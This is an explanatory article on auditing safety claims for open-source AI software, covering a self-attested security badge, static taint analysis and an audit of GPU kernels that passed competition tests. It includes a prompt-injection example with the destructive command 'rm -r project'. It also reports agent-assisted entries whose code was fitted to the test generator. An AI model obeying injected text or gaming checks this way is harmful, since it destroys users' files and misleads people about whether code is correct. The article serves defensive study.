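# Assurance and Independent Audit of Safety Claims for Open-Source AI Software

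## What safety claims, assurance and audit are

Open-source AI software is AI software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Its developers often claim it is safe and support the claim with tests, automatic scans, signed releases and documentation, most of which they produce themselves. Assurance means both justified confidence in such a claim and the work of producing evidence for it. An audit is one source of assurance, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence to determine whether claims are accurate or a project meets a standard.

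Finance, aviation and consumer products have had outside examiners for decades, but AI has few so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the leading AI companies as of December 2025. It found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user and that public reporting was sparse. Open-source projects differ because outsiders can get the code without asking, though that doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it carefully.

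### Libraries, agents and weights

Open-source AI software includes libraries, agent programs and model weights. A library is code that other programs call, for instance to read a model from disk. An agent program connects a language model to tools such as a file system, a browser or an email account, so the model's output triggers actions. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and people release them as files for others to run.

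A programmer can repair a fault in a library by editing its source code, but an AI model's weights have no equivalent line to edit. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, therefore wrote a separate definition for AI. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* quotes its four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a person who wants to modify a system needs the software that prepared the training data and the software that trained the system, as well as the weights.

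Many well-known downloadable models fall short of this. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, names Llama, Mixtral and Granite as systems that do not comply, and lists OLMo among its examples of open-source AI. The wider term "open-weight model" covers any model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the training code and data are public. Outsiders who have only the weights can run the model, measure its answers and train it further. To check a developer's claim to have kept certain dangerous texts out of the training data, they can only look for traces of those texts in the model's behaviour.

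### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles the message, the receiver computes a different number and detects the error. A matching checksum is therefore good evidence against accidental errors, but it is no evidence against tampering, because an attacker who rewrites the message can also recompute the checksum. To detect tampering, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key as well as the message.

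An AI agent can do the same damage by mistake or because of an attack. It may delete a folder because the model misinterpreted a request, or because a stranger planted an instruction in a web page that the agent opened, an attack known as prompt injection.

Writers disagree on what "safety" and "security" mean. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues note. Brundage and colleagues do the same, and keep "security" for protecting the system itself, its surroundings and its users' data. This broad sense of safety is more convenient for comparing projects. In this sense, a safety claim is a statement that a given version of a system, used under given conditions, will not cause a given harm at more than a given rate. A security claim is a safety claim about harm that an attacker tries to cause.

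### "This agent is safe with your files"

Few projects state their claims so fully. Suppose an agent's web page promises that it is safe with your files. The promise addresses a real harm, since Brundage and colleagues give the permanent deletion of critical files as an example of unintended behaviour, but it is too vague to be proved wrong. If the agent wiped a folder, its developers could answer that the user had worded the request badly, used an old release or switched off a setting.

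In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable when it is precise enough to be false and when evidence and argument can help show how likely it is to be true. The promise about files becomes verifiable once someone specifies the details it leaves out.

| Part of the claim | What the promise leaves open | A testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Any release, with any model behind it | Release 2.4, with one named model and the default settings |
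| Conditions of use | Any task on any computer | Office tasks on a laptop, with write access to one project folder |
| Harm | Whatever "safe" means | The agent deletes or overwrites a file that the user did not ask it to change |
| Threat model | No attacker, or any attacker | An attacker can write the text of one document in the folder, but cannot otherwise reach the computer |
| Tolerated failure rate | Never, or seldom | At most one ordinary task in 1,000, and at most one attack attempt in 100 |

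A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they would have, and what is to be protected. It should specify the version of the system as carefully as the attacker. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes around a model that make an earlier finding out of date. Enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or rewriting the standing instructions changes the risk, even if the model file stays the same. They want every conclusion to include the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on. Users of an open-source agent can change all of these on their own machines, so they may learn little about their own copy from a result for the default settings.

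A claim of a lower failure rate needs more testing. If the agent fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tasks all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that chance drops below 5% only after 2,995 tasks. With the same confidence, 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 100, which is ten times the rate claimed in the table.

This arithmetic works only for accidents, and only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. An attacker doesn't pick tasks at random but tries variations until one works and then repeats it. If the software is open source, he can also rehearse on his own copy. A rate for attacks is therefore meaningful only if the report also states how skilled the attackers were, how many attempts they had and whether they could adapt after each failure.

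Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence lay out such reasoning as claims, arguments and evidence. The 2020 report draws inspiration from approaches of this kind and notes that researchers have begun to apply the scheme to AI. The evidence here might be 2,995 clean runs. The argument, which connects the runs to the claim, is that the tasks were typical and that the test program recorded every deletion. If the test program missed files that the agent overwrote, even this many runs prove very little. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, for example that the agent cannot write outside its project folder. A reviewer can check that one by reading the code that grants permissions, but this would not show what the agent does inside the folder. Brundage and colleagues also warn that combining safe components does not always produce a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests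 in a chat may help to carry them out when an agent program chains many steps together.

### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

People often use these four words as if they were one. Brundage and colleagues separate them as follows.

- Verification confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.
- Evaluation measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.
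- Assessment is the general word for work that involves evaluation, verification or both.
- An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

Running the agent on 3,000 tasks and counting the lost files is an evaluation. If the project has already published a count of zero, repeating the runs to check that figure is verification. Either can be part of an audit, but an audit also needs requirements to measure against. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, requires the auditor to have them before the audit begins. An auditor who received only the promise about files would have to write the table first.

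The general definition of an audit requires a qualified party but not an external one, so a project's own staff can conduct an audit. The 2026 paper proposes a narrower practice, "frontier AI auditing", in which a third party does the work with deep access to non-public information. It also grades these audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. The paper was written with closed-weight models in mind and says that only part of its scheme suits open-weight ones, since much of the scheme exists to get around access problems that open release may remove. Its definitions apply to open-weight models without change.

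### Who produced the evidence

The ISO/IEC standard sorts examiners by their relation to what they examine. First-party evidence comes from the provider or from an outside consultant whom the provider controls. It includes self-attestation, a project's own statement that it meets a set of criteria. Second-party evidence comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a company that inspects a library before building on it. Third-party evidence comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

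Other papers define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" for evaluators under contract and "third-party" for independent ones. A security firm that a project hires but leaves free to reach its own conclusions is a second party in that usage and can be a third party in the ISO/IEC sense. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across finance, health, the environment and other fields, Raji, Xu and colleagues add that some people would call such a firm a third party but not call its work external oversight, because the project pays for it. They also count a regulator's review of a medical AI tool as third-party, while ISO/IEC lists regulators as examples of second parties.

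They advise looking past the label to the actual arrangements. For the cases ahead, an independent external audit means an audit by a party outside the project that has no stake in the result and decides its own conclusions. Whether an examiner fits that description depends on who pays, who sets the scope, what the examiner may see and who decides what to publish.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but that this rule alone is too weak. They would like auditing to move towards payment from sources other than the audited company. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and other professions treat a single client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

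An audit's scope is the versions, components, questions and working time it covers. A project that sets the scope can steer the auditor towards its best code, even if the findings are honest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry in response to what they find. An auditor independent of the provider can still choose a poor scope. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face-recognition products for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. Some of those rates turned out to differ by as much as a hundredfold.

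An examiner's access can range from sending questions to a running model to inspecting its weights, training data and internal records. Examiners also need access to computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises. In these cases, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. Open weights remove the dependence on others for model access, but a large model still needs expensive hardware, and a company that lends the hardware can withdraw it.

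**Who decides what to publish.** Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a hiring software company that helped publish the results of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA; the reporting on that audit was conflicted. A project can reasonably ask to correct factual errors in a draft. If it can also cut findings, or publish the verdict without the list of exclusions, readers will think the auditor checked more than it did. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to state why they built an evaluation and which contexts its results apply to.

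### Why public code is not an audit

Publishing code settles much of the question of access but none of the other questions. Anyone may read the imaginary agent's code, but that does not mean anyone competent has checked it for faults that could cause the loss of files and recorded which parts they covered. Popular projects do attract unpaid scrutiny, and *FLARE-AI* lists its advantages as a larger pool of possible examiners, a wider range of expertise and a faster response to new problems. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profit groups with exposing serious faults in AI systems, while noting that such work is not conventionally called an audit. A bug report describes one fault and gives readers no reason to think that its author looked for others.

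Public code may not show what data trained the model, how a particular user has set up the agent, or whether the file on the download page came from that code.

### Four questions for any case

Badges, test results, audit reports and legal certificates look very different, but the same questions apply to all of them:

1. Which claim did the project make?
2. What evidence supports it?
3. Who produced that evidence?
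4. What remains untested?

Suppose the imaginary project publishes the logs of 300 clean runs of release 2.4 by its own staff. The claim is the one in the table, and the evidence is first-party and covers only accidents. The runs don't test for failure rates below one in 100, or test hostile documents, other models or release 2.5. If the project then pays a security firm to spend two weeks planting instructions in documents, and lets it publish whatever it finds, users gain outside evidence about attacks, but only for release 2.4 and the attacks the firm had time to try.

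## SafeAI: a badge that a project awards itself

SafeAI is a small open-source program that examines the source code of AI agents and reports risks before anyone deploys the agents. Among other things, it checks what an agent can do, which tools it may use and how far it acts on its own. The project holds the "passing" Best Practices badge of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

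OpenSSF's *SafeAI*, the public record of the badge, lists 67 criteria and the project's answers. The project's owner, Ikarus Career Tech, opened the record at 10:19 UTC on 18 August 2026. The project earned the badge at 12:12, in the same second as the last change to its answers. No outside reviewer had to approve the answers, so the badge is a self-attestation.

### How a project earns the badge

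A project enters the address of its code repository on the badge website. The site's software inspects the repository and fills in the answers it can work out, and someone from the project completes the rest. OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* sets out three grades of criteria:

- MUST: the project has to meet the criterion.
- SHOULD: the project meets it or explains why it does not.
- SUGGESTED: the project has to consider it, but may answer "unmet", usually without giving a reason.

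Where the form allows "not applicable" as an answer, it counts as met. The passing level leaves out criteria that are impractical for a one-person project. Silver is stricter, and gold includes criteria that a small or single-organisation project cannot meet. OpenSSF estimates that only about 10% of the projects pursuing a badge hold the passing level at any one time. BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program* gives figures for May 2023 of 1,019 passing badges among 5,735 registered projects, which is nearer 18%.

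OpenSSF chose self-certification because paying outsiders to examine millions of open-source projects would not scale. It considers the risk of false claims small, since users can check the answers and OpenSSF can override false ones. The site's software also overrides some false answers automatically. It can check whether a licence file exists, but not whether a developer understands secure design.

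The same website offers badges for a newer checklist, the Open Source Project Security Baseline. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) describes three levels of security requirements, all marked MUST. One requires anyone who changes sensitive parts of the repository to log in with more than a password. The badge software automatically marks this as met for every project on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, because GitHub has required such logins since March 2023. Wheeler, who directs supply chain security at the Linux Foundation, calls badge claims "mostly self-assertions" and advises projects to double-check the automatic answers.

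### What SafeAI answered

The documentation criteria require a plain description of the software, instructions for installing and using it, and a reference guide to its inputs and outputs. SafeAI links to a guide that covers its commands, options, exit codes and report formats. Some answers use stock wording from the site's software, such as the statement that the repository holds a "non-trivial" file for contributors. This confirms that the file exists, but not that its advice is useful.

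A project must also have a public automated test suite, explain how to run it and add tests along with major new features. SafeAI uses pytest, a standard Python tool, and requires contributors to write tests for new functions. The criteria suggest, but do not require, that the tests cover most of the code. SafeAI's answer to this criterion mentions a folder of tests and several automatic checks but gives no figure for coverage.

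The badge requires at least one static analysis tool to examine the code before each major release. SafeAI is itself a static analyser, and the project uses another, CodeQL, to inspect its code on every relevant change. The badge only suggests dynamic analysis, which means running the software on varied inputs. The project reports that it does this too, with tests and fuzzing.

The criteria require a published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities and a first response to reports within 14 days. A project that has received no reports in the past six months may answer "not applicable". SafeAI accepts private reports through a form on GitHub and promises in its policy to respond first within 72 hours. The criteria also forbid leaving a vulnerability of medium or higher severity unpatched for more than 60 days after it becomes public. SafeAI answered that its dependencies had no such vulnerabilities.

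How much of this a stranger can check varies from answer to answer.

| SafeAI's answer | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|
| The licence, user guide and release notes exist | All of it, by opening the repository |
| The test suite runs with one command | All of it, by running the command |
| CodeQL and fuzzing run automatically | The public configuration files and the log of runs |
| No old, unpatched vulnerability in a dependency | Most of it, by looking up PyYAML, the only package SafeAI needs to run, in a public database |
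| No working passwords or keys in the repository | Part of it, by scanning the code history with another tool; GitHub does not show the project's own alerts to the public |
| No confirmed static analysis finding awaits repair | Part of it, by running CodeQL again; the project's reasons for dismissing a finding may stay private |
| The main developer knows how to design secure software | Only indirectly, by reading the project's published security model |
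| Private vulnerability reports get a prompt first response | Nothing, unless the people who sent reports speak up |

Two of SafeAI's answers on cryptography don't address the criteria. One criterion is that the software should use only published, expert-reviewed algorithms, and SafeAI replied that users download it over an encrypted connection. Another is that the software should not contain home-made cryptographic functions, and SafeAI replied by describing how users verify downloads. These mistakes don't matter to users, because SafeAI says elsewhere that it implements no encryption, so the criteria hardly apply. But they show that a project can earn the badge without anyone noticing that an answer is irrelevant.

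Nothing in the record indicates that SafeAI's answers are false. Many of them link to evidence, and the project reports doing several things that the criteria suggest but do not require, such as fuzzing and scanning every change.

### Do these practices go with fewer vulnerabilities?

OpenSSF's *Best Practices Badge Program* describes projects that follow the practices as "more likely to produce higher-quality secure software". Researchers have tested a related idea with Scorecard, an OpenSSF program that inspects a repository without asking the project any questions and scores 18 security practices from 0 to 10. OpenSSF introduced Scorecard in November 2020, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026).

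Scorecard's total is a weighted average of its checks. A critical check has a weight of 10, a high-risk check 7.5, a medium-risk check 5 and a low-risk check 2.5. The check for a Best Practices badge is low-risk. If all 18 checks apply, the weights add up to 105, so the badge can raise the total by at most a quarter of a point. Most totals are low. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) found a median of 2.9 among 5,937 research software repositories, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation.

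*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), an early study of scores and vulnerabilities, examined 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Each extra point in a package's total Scorecard score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, though the score explained only about 4% of the variation. The researchers had expected the opposite and suspected that popularity was the reason. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and software with more users attracts more testing and more attacks. The sample also excluded packages with no reported vulnerabilities, so well-run packages with a clean record could not affect the result.

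A larger study, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security* (Zahan, 2025), found the opposite. Zahan counted open vulnerabilities in each of 145,817 npm repositories and its dependencies. She matched repositories in the top quarter of scores (a total of only 3 or more) with lower-scoring ones of similar size, age, popularity and activity. The higher-scoring repositories had 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities on average (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 5.7). They also replaced vulnerable dependencies about 217 days sooner once a fix was available, although only 15% of the packages had data on this.

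In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, Zahan and Williams (2025) split the repositories at the median score instead and matched them on fewer characteristics. High scorers had 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities but replaced vulnerable dependencies about 75 days later than low scorers. The link between high scores and fewer open vulnerabilities therefore looks fairly robust, but the link with faster repair seems to depend on the method.

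Even the more robust link may not be causal. Matching accounts only for characteristics the researchers recorded. A company that pays experienced developers may get high scores and few vulnerabilities for that reason alone. The data also cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether the practices came before the improvement. One of Scorecard's checks, with a weight of 7.5, is whether the project has open vulnerabilities, so the total score may be linked to the vulnerability count partly because it includes that check.

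When Zahan looked at practices individually, code review was associated with more vulnerabilities. She suggests this is because reviewers find more of the existing faults. If she is right, a low vulnerability count can come from good code or from a lack of scrutiny.

Differences in project size can also make comparisons misleading. *AgOSS* (2026) examined 66 repositories of agricultural software. The 55 built specifically for farming had a lower median score than the 11 general-purpose ones (3.3 against 5.2), but fewer known vulnerabilities. They also relied on fewer outside packages, and the number of vulnerabilities per package did not differ between the two groups. The general-purpose projects were much larger, with an average of 983 contributors against 17.

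None of these results is about the badge. Zahan had to leave out the badge check because 99.8% of the repositories scored zero on it. The studies also concern faults in a project's own code and dependencies, whereas people install SafeAI mainly to find faults in their own.

### How a static analyser finds a fault

Imagine an agent that summarises a web page and saves the summary as a note. Its program has four lines:

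```python
page = fetch(url)
answer = model("Summarise this page: " + page)
command = "save-note " + answer
os.system(command)
```

The last line passes text to the operating system, which runs it as a command. Suppose a hidden instruction in the page causes the model to output "done; rm -r project". On many systems a semicolon separates one command from the next, so the computer would save a note that reads "done" and then delete the folder called "project".

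A static analyser can find this fault without running the program. A common method, taint analysis, goes as follows:

1. The analyser breaks the text of the program down into assignments and function calls.
2. It has a list of sources, meaning functions whose results an outsider can influence. `fetch` is on the list, so the analyser marks `page` as untrusted.
3. It passes the mark along. `answer` depends on `page`, and `command` depends on `answer`, so both become untrusted too.
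4. It has a list of sinks, meaning functions that can do damage. `os.system` is on that list and receives an untrusted value, so the analyser reports a finding, usually with a severity.

An analyser written for ordinary software might lose the mark at the second line, because it has no rule for what a model does with text. LLMSafe, another open-source scanner for AI agents, avoids this by tracking the model's output as well as the user's input.

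False alarms arise when the analyser doesn't recognise a safeguard. For example, the developer could add a line that stops the program unless the answer consists only of letters and spaces. That would defeat the attack by blocking the semicolon, but an analyser that doesn't recognise the check would still report the fault.

Taint analysis can miss an attack when the path is not visible in the code. In many agents, the model chooses a tool while the program is running, so no line of code connects the web page to the dangerous function. An article on the developer site DZone describes a method in which the analyser assumes that the model could carry text from any tool that reads untrusted text to any tool that can do damage. The path is broken if a person must approve the action. This method catches attacks that ordinary taint analysis would miss, but it also flags every agent that can both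 read email and send it without approval, however well the agent's model resists manipulation.

Better rules can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate both. If an analyser always finished and was never wrong, a programmer could write a program that runs it on the program's own source code and makes a dangerous call only if the verdict is "safe". The program would then make the call after a verdict of "safe" and stop without making it after a verdict of "dangerous", so either verdict would be wrong. Therefore no such analyser can exist. An analyser that flagged every program would miss no dangerous ones, but it would be useless.

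Some faults also fall outside any list of sources and sinks. If the model misinterprets a request and deletes the wrong folder, the code may contain only a permitted call to a delete function, and nothing in the program shows whether the user wanted that folder deleted.

### What "no open finding of medium severity" promises

According to SafeAI's badge record, on the day of submission the project knew of no confirmed, exploitable finding of medium or higher severity that still needed fixing. This is similar to a rule that a project may have against releasing anything while a static analysis finding of that severity is open. For the badge, medium severity starts at 4.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

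Suppose a release has ten medium-severity faults and the analyser reports six of them. The developers fix four, mistakenly dismiss one as a false alarm and wrongly rate the other as low. The project has kept its rule because no medium finding is open, but six of the ten faults are still in the release.

Meeting the rule therefore means that one version of one tool, run with certain settings on certain files, left no finding that the developers both accepted and rated medium or higher. This has some value because it stops developers from shipping faults they know about. A user who wants to rely on it should ask which tool ran, which files it skipped, and how many findings the developers dismissed and why.

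The same goes for a company that runs SafeAI on its own agent and releases the agent only if the report is clean. A clean report is only as reliable as SafeAI is at finding the risks.

### Does SafeAI find the risks it looks for?

None of the 67 criteria requires a project to measure how well its software does its job. An analyser that missed nine risks in ten could meet them all, as long as it had a licence, documentation, tests and a way to report vulnerabilities. OpenSSF states at the top of each badge record that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects. SafeAI gave no detection rate in its answers because none was required. It says that it documents the limits of its assurance, and it treats false alarms and misses as bugs that users can report.

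If the test suite includes sample agents with known risks, passing it shows that SafeAI finds the risks in those samples. But developers who write both the rules and the samples tend to test for what they have already thought of. Learning how well SafeAI works on other people's agents would require testing it on agents its developers have not seen.

An outside group could collect 200 agents, 40 with a known risk and 160 without, and run one fixed release of SafeAI on all of them. If SafeAI flagged 34 of the 40 risky agents and 16 of the other 160, its detection rate would be 85% and its false alarm rate 10%. With only 40 risky agents, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%.

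In this trial, 34 of the 50 warnings (68%) are correct, but the share is that high only because a fifth of the agents are risky. If one agent in 100 had such a risk in ordinary use, a company that scanned 1,000 agents would get eight or nine correct warnings and about 99 false ones, and its developers might soon stop reading them. A useful report would therefore give both the detection rate and the false alarm rate for each kind of risk, since a good result on tool permissions is little evidence of a good result on prompts.

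The choice of test agents matters as much as the arithmetic. Risks planted by the testers are easy to count but may be easier to spot than real ones. With real agents, experts have to decide which ones are risky, and they can overlook things too. A trial could use both kinds and also run a simple text search for dangerous function names on the same agents. If the search found 32 of the 40 risks, SafeAI's 34 would be less impressive.

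Such a trial would measure how SafeAI handles ordinary mistakes. A claim about hostile code would need a separate test, with agents written to evade SafeAI's rules.

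## Matrix code that passed every test in a competition

A fair trial of SafeAI would need test agents that its developers had never seen, because programs that pass one set of tests can still fail on similar inputs. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five highest-ranked programs from a public competition, all of which had passed the competition's tests. Each failed at least three times on new inputs of the same kinds.

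GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write software for graphics processors (GPUs), held the competition in the summer of 2026. Entrants wrote kernels, programs that carry out one calculation on a GPU. The organisers tested each kernel and ranked the ones that passed from fastest to slowest. The winning kernel ran in 1.22 milliseconds, 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

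### The task and the two tolerances

The kernels had to perform QR factorisation, which writes a square matrix A as the product of two simpler matrices, Q and R. The columns of Q have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. For example:

```
  A            Q              R
3   2      0.6  -0.8        5  10
4  11  =   0.8   0.6   ×    0   5
```

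Programs use this to solve systems of equations and to fit curves to data. Because a computer stores each number with limited precision, the Q and R it returns are slightly wrong. The competition's checker therefore required every returned number to be finite and set two tolerances:

- **Factorisation.** Multiplying A by Qᵀ (Q with its rows and columns swapped) should give R. The difference may be at most 20*n*ε times the size of A.
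- **Orthogonality.** Multiplying Q by Qᵀ should give the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference may be at most 100*n*ε.

*n* is the number of rows, ε is 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012), and the size of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. For a matrix with 512 rows, the first tolerance is about 0.12% of the size of A.

Both tolerances grow with *n*, so the checker is less strict with large matrices. The auditors measured this by rounding the inputs to 8 of their 24 significant binary digits before calling NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected all 300 of the resulting outputs for matrices with 32 or 176 rows, but only 49 of 450 for matrices with 1,024 rows or more. An output for a large matrix can therefore still pass after a considerable loss of accuracy.

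### New inputs from the same generator

The organisers had checked each entry on 22 cases, then checked and timed it on 12 more, which were scored. The auditors used the organisers' checker and input generator and the same model of GPU. They generated 1,050 cases from every combination of seven matrix sizes, ten families of matrix, five settings for how sensitive the matrix is to small errors, and three random seeds. Some settings had no effect on some families, so 945 of the inputs were distinct.

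| Competition rank | Failures in 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 audit cases | Matrix families with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 155 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 46 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 327 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 357 | 10 of 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Some of the winner's failures were severe. At three of the seven sizes, it returned infinite or undefined numbers for every rank-deficient matrix (one in which some columns are combinations of others). NVIDIA's routine handled all of these matrices.

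The winner failed 155 cases, about 15% of the total, but a user who works mostly with one kind of matrix could see far more failures or hardly any, because the audit gave every family equal weight. The auditors also did not repeat the failed QR runs in a fresh environment. When they did this for a sister competition on another factorisation, Cholesky, one entry that had failed on 85 inputs passed all 15 repeats, for reasons they could not explain. A few of the QR failures might be equally erratic. A general fault in the test setup is unlikely, since the baseline passed every case.

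Nobody at the competition chose what the auditors examined. The auditors do have an interest in the subject, because they are building tools for checking such software and the results support the case for such tools. Readers can check the results themselves, because the auditors published their record and the organisers publish the checker and the generator. GPU MODE's platform also releases entries after a contest, as *KernelBot* (Zhang, Sirovatka and colleagues, 2025) describes. But the source code from an earlier QR round is missing from the public collection, so outsiders cannot currently replay that part of the audit.

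### Code written for the test inputs

Four of the five kernels contained code that detected how the generator had built a matrix and then used a special method for it. For matrices with 1,024 rows, one kernel checked four matrices in each batch. If they matched the generator's pattern for nearly rank-deficient matrices, the kernel factorised only 768 of the 1,024 columns. This saves time and can keep the results within the tolerances, because the other columns add almost nothing new. But the four matrices may not represent the rest of the batch, and a matrix from another source may resemble the pattern without having the property that makes the shortcut safe.

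In *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026) define gaming as earning a better grade than a program deserves because it does well on the difficult cases in the test but not on all difficult cases. The definition covers accidents as well as deliberate cheating. Choosing a method to suit the input is normal in good numerical software, but it becomes gaming when the program recognises little beyond the test examples.

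The fourth-ranked kernel had only three failures. It used its own fast methods for some inputs and fell back on a standard routine for others. The auditors labelled an output as a fallback when it matched that of NVIDIA's routine in every bit. Every output with that label passed, and all three failures came from the kernel's own methods. The low total therefore understates how often the new code fails when it runs, because the reliable standard routine handled some of the inputs.

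A speed contest also gives entrants a reason to use the safe route less. In *Auto-research with codex*, the entrant sankalp recalls repeatedly telling a coding agent to rely less on fallbacks.

### What the coding agents did

The organisers invited entries from "you and your agents", and the platform let agents submit code and read the results directly. With OpenAI's agent Codex, sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days and finished 12th of 183, outside the group that the auditors examined. Another participant, whose kernel came fifth and was the one that failed in all ten families, reported nearly 2,000 experiments with agents in 15 days. Both participants said that QR was new to them.

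Demmel and colleagues describe an unnamed QR contest that drew about 15,000 submissions. A leading entrant declined an invitation to an event, saying he had read neither the specification nor the code a language model had written for him. The next day, several people reported that some leading programs crashed on matrix sizes that were not in the test code.

The auditors did not compare kernels written by agents with kernels written by people, so their findings don't show that agents write worse ones. Not every entrant has explained how their code was written, either. But agents clearly increased the number of attempts. An entrant who can try a thousand variants against the same checker has a thousand chances to find one that fits the tests better than it fits the task. The auditors also used agents, Claude Code and Codex, to run their checks under human direction.

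### What a passed test proves

A failed test proves that a program has a fault, provided the test itself is right, but a passed test proves only that one version of the program gave an acceptable answer to one input on one machine. To prove more by testing alone, a developer has to try every possible input. The LLVM Project (2025), which develops open-source compilers, does this for mathematical functions with few possible inputs, such as the 65,536 possible values of a single 16-bit number. When a function has too many inputs to try, the project tests a large random sample. A 32-by-32 matrix of 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values, which is far too many to test.

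Developers often report test coverage instead, the share of the code that the tests execute. The following function is supposed to return the larger of two numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return a
```

The last line should return `b`. Suppose the developer tests that `larger(5, 3)` gives 5 and that `larger(2, 2)` gives 2. Both tests pass, and together they run every line and both outcomes of the comparison, so coverage is 100%. But the function is wrong whenever the second number is larger. Coverage measures only which code the tests run, so it can be complete even when the tests would miss a wrong answer. An outside audit can therefore find faults in a library that already had a test suite, such as safetensors.

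A property test would easily catch this fault. The developer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates inputs and checks the rule. Here, the result must equal one of the two numbers and be at least as large as both. If the program draws pairs at random from 1 to 100, nearly half of them expose the fault, and the chance that ten pairs all miss it is about 0.1%.

The competition's checker was already a property test, since it judged Q and R by two rules instead of comparing them with a list of correct answers. The audit caught hundreds of failures with the same rules, which the organisers had applied to too few inputs.

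Fuzzing also uses generated inputs, but in large numbers and with the aim of making the program fail. It often looks for crashes and corrupted memory, which are faults regardless of what the correct output is. To find wrong answers as well, a developer can compare the program's output with that of a slower, more precise program. dipankarsarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reproduces three types of bug that pass the usual check of AI-written kernels, which uses one matrix shape, one number format and one random seed. Fuzzing against a more precise reference catches them.

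### How much *n* passes are worth

After *n* passes without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is below 3/*n*. This follows from the earlier formula for the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since 1 − *p* is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, that chance is at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. If *p* is 3/*n* or higher, the chance is therefore at most e⁻³, which is just under 5%. The rule gives the earlier 1% bound for 300 clean runs. For 12 passes, the bound is 25%, so even 12 perfectly random scored cases would have been weak evidence.

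The formula assumes that nobody has fitted the program to the tests. The fifth-ranked kernel failed 34% of the audit cases. If the scored cases had been 12 random draws from the same mix, its chance of passing them all would have been 0.66¹², or 0.7%, so luck is unlikely to explain its clean score. The scored cases may have been easier, and the entrant could keep changing the kernel until it passed. A program changed until it passes a set of tests will pass them again, however often it fails others.

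The test inputs must also come from the same mix as the inputs in real use. Suppose a kernel fails on every rank-deficient matrix and no others. If one test matrix in 1,000 is rank-deficient, the kernel has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests, and a tester who sees it pass will correctly report a failure rate below 1% for that mix of matrices. But an engineer whose matrices are rank-deficient one time in five will see it fail 20% of the time.

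The bound gives no assurance against an attacker. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 32-bit number. A random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing it, so a million random tests would almost certainly all pass. An attacker who finds the number by reading the source code can trigger the misbehavior on the first attempt.

### Tests that are expensive to game

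Fountoulakis and colleagues conclude that a kernel needs a stated accuracy requirement and must meet it on every code path. Someone must first find those paths, and when the source code is public, coverage tools help by showing which branches each test ran. Each path then needs its own evidence, because 300 passes through a fallback provide no evidence about the fast method.

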